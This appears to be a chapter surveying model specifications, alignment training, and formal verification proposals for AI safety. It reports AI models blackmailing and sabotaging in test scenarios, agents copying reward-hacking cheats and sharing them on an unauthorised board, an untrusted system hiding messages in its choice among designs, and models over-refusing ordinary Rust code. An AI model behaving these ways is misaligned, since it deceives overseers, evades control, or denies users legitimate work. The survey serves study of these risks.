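Some developers also describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec contains principles, detailed rules and sample responses. Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should act and why. Developers use such documents to write and grade training data. Outsiders can read and criticise the documents, which they cannot usefully do with a model's billions of parameters.

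In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where these documents give no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". For each pair, AI models wrote a request that set the two values against each other, plus versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. One request was for a paragraph that promises a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs.

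Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, at that time the only detailed document of its kind that the public could read. Three models acted as judges, and the majority decided. They judged 1,000 random requests and 1,000 on which OpenAI's models had disagreed strongly:

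| Result | Random requests | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Within the second group, the rate at which no model complied rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest.

Zhang and colleagues take failure by all five models as a sign that the document is at fault, and some of their cases support this. If a user asks for risky information that might serve legitimate research, answering may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions". But the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish a contradiction in the document from a request that all five models handle badly. The requests were also designed to cause conflict, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users run into one. Even for about 95% of the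 requests with strong disagreement, at least one model gave a passing answer.

A response can also comply with the Model Spec without being good. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models rightly refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others did not, but the judges found every answer compliant. Here the Model Spec is a partial specification, like the rule that a chess program must play legal moves.

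The judges often disagreed about what the document means. Asked for a home-school science course that leaves out evolution and climate change, one OpenAI model wrote an outline without them. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied because the outline contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science broke the requirement to be factual. Over 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. Given how often each judge objected, they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. The usual measure of agreement compares the two:

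(0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Whether a response counted as compliant therefore depended quite heavily on who was judging, so a requirement like that does not yet determine whether a given behaviour is allowed.

The method is more useful for fixing a document than for rejecting it. Like TiCoder, it uses disagreement to find the questions that most need an answer, and the document's writers can then add a rule or an example. Some failures are not caused by gaps in the document and need a different remedy. For example, several larger models refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust because the request used the word "unsafe", a standard term in Rust.

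The study does not cover the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, that document mostly explains reasons and leaves room for judgement. This approach probably produces fewer outright contradictions, but it also makes it easier for two judges to reach different verdicts.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

A clear document is of little use if training on it does not change what the model does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, a model managing a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other scenarios, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

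The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, by then an old model, several kinds of extra training, and measured how often it misbehaved across the three scenarios. Tokens are words or pieces of words:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
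| Advising users on their own dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the weakest set of transcripts achieved little, even though the assistant did the right thing in every one. Training worked better when the responses came from a model given an extra instruction, for example to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so that only its effect on the responses remained. Those responses more often explained why the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary training. This worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

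The advice data are the most interesting because they differ so much from the test. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Claude wrote these data by drafting a response and then revising it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%. This suggests that the constitution contributed a lot, but the comparison removed both the constitution and the second draft, so it cannot show how much each mattered.

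In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary conversations. The benefit of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results show that a written document can influence a model's behaviour well beyond the cases it mentions, but they do not verify that the model conforms to the document. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they did not test, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward-hack if its training encouraged that.

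When a model has been trained on scenarios like those in a test, passing the test is especially weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

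Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, because some of the many datasets Kutasov and colleagues tried barely helped. Developers can sometimes find training that generalizes widely, but they have to run it and measure the result to know whether it does. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes the stories work.

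It may also get harder to tell why a model behaved as it did. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the reasoning that decides a model's action never appears in its text, a reader cannot tell whether the model refused to blackmail Kyle for the reasons in the constitution or because it recognised a test. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor the model's internal activity directly.

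### Cheating that spreads through a team

All these tests examined one model at a time. Developers now also let many agents build on each other's work, and a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In most experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

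When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In assume-guarantee terms, the test of a lone agent supports a conditional guarantee that the agent will probably not cheat if no agent has cheated before it. If every agent kept this guarantee without fail, the record would stay clean forever, by the same induction that Misra and Chandy used. But if 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. Once one agent has cheated, the assumption is false for every agent that later reads the record.

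The team's rules can make the first cheat even more likely. When the instructions included the true statement that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without the statement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. The statement described the solution specification, which in this case conflicted with the rule against cheating, but it did not permit cheating.

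Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Copying was still common, so the record probably also encourages it by showing agents a method that works. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

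The models' parameters never changed during the experiments, but the team behaved differently as its record grew. The team therefore fits Melanie Mitchell's idea of a complex adaptive system, in which simple fixed parts can form a whole that adapts. A developer who had tested only single agents would have missed this change.

It is less certain how far the result extends. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents did. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports 200 runs of Anthropic's coding agent on a software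 project containing a planted, approved cheat. The agent never copied the cheat, which agrees with Vaid's result for Claude, but it never removed the cheat either.

Agents have also shared cheats outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged methods on an unauthorised message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread between agents. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have needed little persuading.

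Timely warnings helped in Vaid's experiments. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the cheat had already been accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the code is accepted. Engineers could specify this acceptance rule exactly and prove that the software enforces it, but somebody would still have to make sure the hidden tests were right.

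## Proposals to build AI around a formal specification

Hidden tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, so some researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general form of this idea. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, needs three things:

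- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Zave and Jackson would call the safety specification a requirement, despite its name, because it describes the world and not the machine. The world model contains the domain assumptions.

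Suppose a neural network helps a drone to hover near a target. If the drone is now x metres to one side, then a second later its position is

x/2 + u + w

Here a simple stabiliser halves the distance, u is the network's correction and w is the effect of the wind. Ordinary software limits the correction to 1 metre in either direction, and the engineers assume that the wind never moves the drone more than half a metre in a second. The safety specification requires the drone to stay within 3 metres of the target. If it is within 3 metres now, it will be at most 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 metres away a second later, so a drone that starts within the limit stays within it. The proof holds for any network, even one trained to crash the drone, so nobody has to examine the network's parameters.

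The proof also doesn't depend on a weather forecast, because it covers every sequence of gusts within the assumed limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way. The world model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks all of it. Such caution makes a system less useful. If gusts could move the drone 0.6 metres, the engineers would have to limit the network's corrections to 0.9 metres.

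If nobody can be sure of a limit, the guarantee becomes a probability. When the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe for n steps. If one second in a million brings a gust that is too strong, that probability is 99.6% for an hour's flight and about 7.5% for a month's. These figures are correct only if the engineers' estimate of one in a million is right.

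### How strong each part has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
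| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests guided by the system's internal states | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

A constitution that an AI model interprets is a level 2 specification, because it is written in ordinary language and depends on a system that nobody fully understands. Anthropic's no-crash proofs combine a level 3 specification with a level 9 verifier. This gives a sound limit, but the proofs may be too long to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people can read the few hundred lines of a proof checker instead of the proofs themselves.

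A high level for one part does not make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 1 world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen, so even a flawless proof based on it shows only that the system is safe if those predictions are right.

The specification is hardest to write for general systems. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a world model that predicts what happens to people who follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider requiring that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but engineers have no reliable way to read a model's beliefs. A larger system can be easier to specify than one of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

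### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed a more ambitious plan, in which powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety rules. Secure chips would also check proofs before a drone could take off or a laboratory machine could start, and would erase their own cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with the chips. AI would discover how to do a task, and engineers or other AI systems would turn the method into ordinary code that can be verified, so most of the programs would not be neural networks.

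They argue that this is probably the only way to control an AI more capable than people:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Computers have a finite number of states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
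5. People therefore need technology that has a proof of safety.

Step 3 is right about a computer that the axioms describe completely, because one could in principle check every state. It does not hold for claims about the outside world, which may lack a proof only because the axioms are too weak to exclude an imaginary world in which the harm occurs. For example, the drone formula allows a gust of any strength until somebody adds a limit, even if the drone flies indoors.

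Step 4 is also uncertain, because a violation can exist that no one can find in practice. An attacker could get past a cryptographic lock by guessing its 128-bit key, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try. Cryptographers assume, without proof, that no method is much faster. Omohundro accepts this and recommends adding such assumptions to the axioms, but as few as possible. The argument therefore gives a good reason to prefer systems with proofs, especially against a capable attacker, but it does not show that every system without one is unsafe.

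### Rules and data that nobody has

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published an essay arguing that such proofs could not provide strong guarantees about the physical world. The main argument is roughly this:

1. A proof about physical events needs rules from which those events follow.
2. Physics, chemistry and biology do not have anything like a complete set of such rules.
3. Even with complete rules, one would need data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular person's cells, in more detail than anyone can collect.
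4. So nobody can prove that an AI system's actions will be safe in the physical world.

Omohundro rejects the second premise because the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has its own well-tested models, he argues. But knowing the fundamental laws does not provide usable rules for how a cell behaves. Even for something as simple as water freezing under high pressure, scientists need measurements to find out which approximations work.

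Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the third premise in a footnote. Even a perfect model of physics, they write, would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow for what remains unknown.

Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify instead of having to verify whatever already exists. For example, if nobody can predict how long a program's search for a solution will take, the programmer can make it stop after a minute and switch to a safe fallback, and can then prove that the program always responds in time. The same reply answers the worry that Rice's theorem rules out verification. Similarly, an engineer can often calculate a safe limit without predicting exactly what will happen, as with the drone.

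These replies work for things that people build. Nobody can redesign the human body or the weather to make them easier to verify, and someone still has to find a safe limit on their behaviour. Dickson's argument is therefore strongest where an AI system's effects depend mainly on things that nobody designed.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, people could build a sufficiently accurate world model. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can learn by trial and error, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might carry out.

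Proponents of these proposals are more convincing when they say that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, answers that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. But a list of threats leaves things out too. An explicit model also has the advantage that a monitor can compare it with what happens.

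### Harmless DNA

Both sides have argued about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus and pay a laboratory to produce it. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the AI that designs the molecules would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and the synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety.

Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also have to cover chemistry at the level of quantum mechanics. The figure is rhetorical, but nobody today could write down the necessary axioms.

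Omohundro responded that they had never meant for a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine makes nothing else. The 2023 paper reads as more ambitious than that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro also co-wrote, is ambitious on this point too, and gives the example of an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a cautious limit.

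The list does make the problem manageable. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement R is that the machine's products harm nobody, and the specification S is that it makes only listed sequences. Comparing a sequence with a list is simple, and engineers could verify the software that does it. The biological question is covered by the domain assumption K, that everything on the list is harmless, even when somebody combines several products. The board has to judge from evidence whether K is true, and no proof about the machine would reveal a mistake in that judgement.

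The list also limits what researchers can do. DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, sequences of 50 letters. A board could approve only a tiny fraction of them one by one, and scientists often want sequences that nobody has made before. If the board instead approves whole families of sequences by a general rule, somebody has to know that the rule excludes every dangerous one, which is the problem the list was supposed to avoid. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about the original proposal. Omohundro's narrower version is feasible and could stop some attacks, but it would slow legitimate research.

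Dalrymple now recommends a similar retreat. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple suggested verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks, rather than trying to verify that a genetic code is not a virus. The masks would reduce the harm from any airborne virus.

### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed. The original plan was to build a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's output take effect only after verifying it against a world model. Demonstrations in areas such as power grids were supposed to help persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

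ARIA has since given up much of this plan. In late 2025 it dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs. It then cancelled the main round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved wrong. Nora Ammann, the new director, adds in the May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

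The results so far are mostly theoretical. Dalrymple said in the interview that a description of the underlying mathematics, hundreds of pages long, was due in September 2026. Programmers had begun work on a database that checks proofs, but no world-modelling tools were available to try. Dalrymple expected useful ones at the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work by Myers on the categorical theory of systems that he developed with Libkind. On the practical side, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is still developing and testing its tools with companies.

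Dalrymple believes that safety cases for narrow uses are technically possible, but that it is too late for this approach to stop anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence. The tools would need to be ready by now, and competition between countries has made a general slowdown unrealistic. Dalrymple now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to build reliable defences and to prove things to each other.

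### What cheap proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that the hard steps were generating the code and proving that it met its specification. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Since the proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries, the order of difficulty has largely reversed, and the specification is now mostly the harder part. The objection that formal verification takes too much expert labour was reasonable in 2024 but now carries little weight for ordinary software.

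Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Making proofs easier to produce weakens this objection only slightly. Part of the difficulty is that computers round their results. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, so a proof that treats the model's numbers as ordinary real numbers may be wrong about the actual model. An AI system can keep track of such details over millions of lines. But it also needs a statement to prove, and nobody knows how to express "this model is honest" as a condition on billions of parameters.

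Making proofs easier to produce does not supply missing knowledge of biology or missing measurements of the world. AI could draft world models and look for errors in them, but Dalrymple estimates that auditing a model of humanity's scientific knowledge might take many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, working with AI's help. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Easier proofs also don't give a company a reason to use a gatekeeper if its competitors don't use one.

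### Checking the plan instead of the model

A less demanding approach is to verify only what an AI agent proposes to do, not how it reached the proposal. Suppose an agent tidying a company's files plans to copy an old file to an archive, compare the two and delete the original if they match. The company requires that no file be deleted without a matching copy. Before the agent acts, a gatekeeper can check that the plan follows this rule, including when the copy doesn't match. For a complicated plan, the agent could supply a proof for the gatekeeper to check.

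Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the gatekeeper approve each plan for a limited time, after which the system must move to a safe state unless its next plan has been approved. A monitor would also look for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it found any, hand control to a simpler backup. This arrangement resembles Sha's Simplex design and has the same weakness, since the backup may depend on the assumption that has just failed.

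Engineers can also verify the software around the agent, such as the program that isolates it from the rest of a network. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that they do not need to list every attack on that software, which would be impossible. If they prove that the software does exactly what its specification says, no attack covered by the proof's model can make it do anything else. Practical evidence comes from HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which, Ammann recalls, verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter that carried people.

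Checking plans against rules can miss harm, because the rules describe actions and the harm often comes from their consequences. Copying a file to the archive could expose a secret if the archive is public. A rule about who may receive emails does not stop an agent from deceiving an approved recipient. An ordinary request could also trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere, and to rule that out, the gatekeeper would need a description of every system the request might reach. An engineer can forbid emails and outside connections altogether, but those abilities are the reason many people want agents.

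Hatfield-Dodds also points out that a user can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent with a few lines of code, which repeatedly query it for the best next action and send each answer to a robot. A gatekeeper can stop this only if it also controls the robot.

### Keeping systems specialised

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose making AI systems easier to specify by giving each one a small number of well-defined tasks. They measure how general a system is by how many tasks outside users can ask it to do, regardless of what tasks it performs internally. By this measure, a company that makes one product is specialised even though it also needs accountants and a sales team.

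Counting a system's functions is an unreliable way to measure how specialised a language model is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a developer might offer a model through a single function that predicts the next piece of text. The count would classify this system as specialised, although people can use that function to translate a letter or write a program. A narrow interface helps only if the specification also restricts the inputs and outputs.

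El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss a mathematical case for generality, known as Stein's paradox. When estimating three or more unrelated quantities from noisy measurements in the standard setting, a method that uses all the measurements together can have a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity separately, whatever the true values are. They reply that this result doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. In practice, an attacker who plants false data in one area could damage a general system's performance in others. One could add that the paradox concerns the total error, so the estimate of one particular quantity may get worse, which is unacceptable if a patient's dose depends on it.

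In an interview, Dalrymple describes an extreme form of specialisation in which a superintelligent system would work in a sealed environment and answer only questions with a single right answer. If 1,024 designs for a mask were equally acceptable, an untrustworthy system could send out a hidden 10-bit message through its choice among them. The specification would therefore need perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, and the system would have to prove that only its design satisfied them all. Dalrymple guesses that tasks of this kind produce 5 to 12% of GDP.

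That covers a lot of useful work but leaves out around nine tenths of the economy. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software can compete with machine learning on the tasks that machine learning does best, so people will keep using general systems for those tasks and still have to deal with their risks. Specialisation also risks the brittleness that Sussman warned about.

### Leaving people out of the specification

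In *AI alignment at which abstraction level*, Chlipala questions whether the specification has to mention people at all. He observes that discussions of AI alignment usually assume values should come from human beings, and gives an engineering reason to be wary of centring the specification on humans. Proving a whole system correct, as with the internet-controlled light bulb, removes the need to trust the specifications of its internal parts, but not the need to trust the top-level specification. If the top-level specification refers to human wishes or wellbeing, it needs a formal account of people, and no larger proof will expose errors in that account.

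In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala suggests treating the human brain as a "legacy system", an old component that engineers work around where they can. He also suggests testing any specification by imagining that a company's biggest competitor may write any program that satisfies it. *Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* describes the aim as creating regions where reliable reasoning is easier, so that the difficult questions arise only where those regions meet the rest of the world.

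Suppose an AI system runs a power grid, and its specification requires it to keep the current's frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz. Engineers can measure this exactly, and the requirement doesn't mention people. But the frequency depends on the balance between supply and demand, so a hostile competitor could satisfy the specification by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. The engineers could add a requirement that every connected meter receive power. If a storm makes that impossible, somebody has to decide whether a hospital or a factory loses power first, and the meter readings give no reason to favour the hospital.

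The engineers can write the decision as an order of priority, and the system can follow it without any model of human beings. Chlipala's approach works well in cases like this, where people can decide in advance and express the decision in terms of things the system measures. It is much less promising for a tutor or a medical adviser, whose purpose is to change what happens to a person. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* favours formal methods but places human values among the "wishy-washy domains" that formal specifications do not capture. A specification for a tutor could refer to exam results instead of understanding, but Chlipala's imaginary competitor would then write a program that teaches pupils only to pass the exam.
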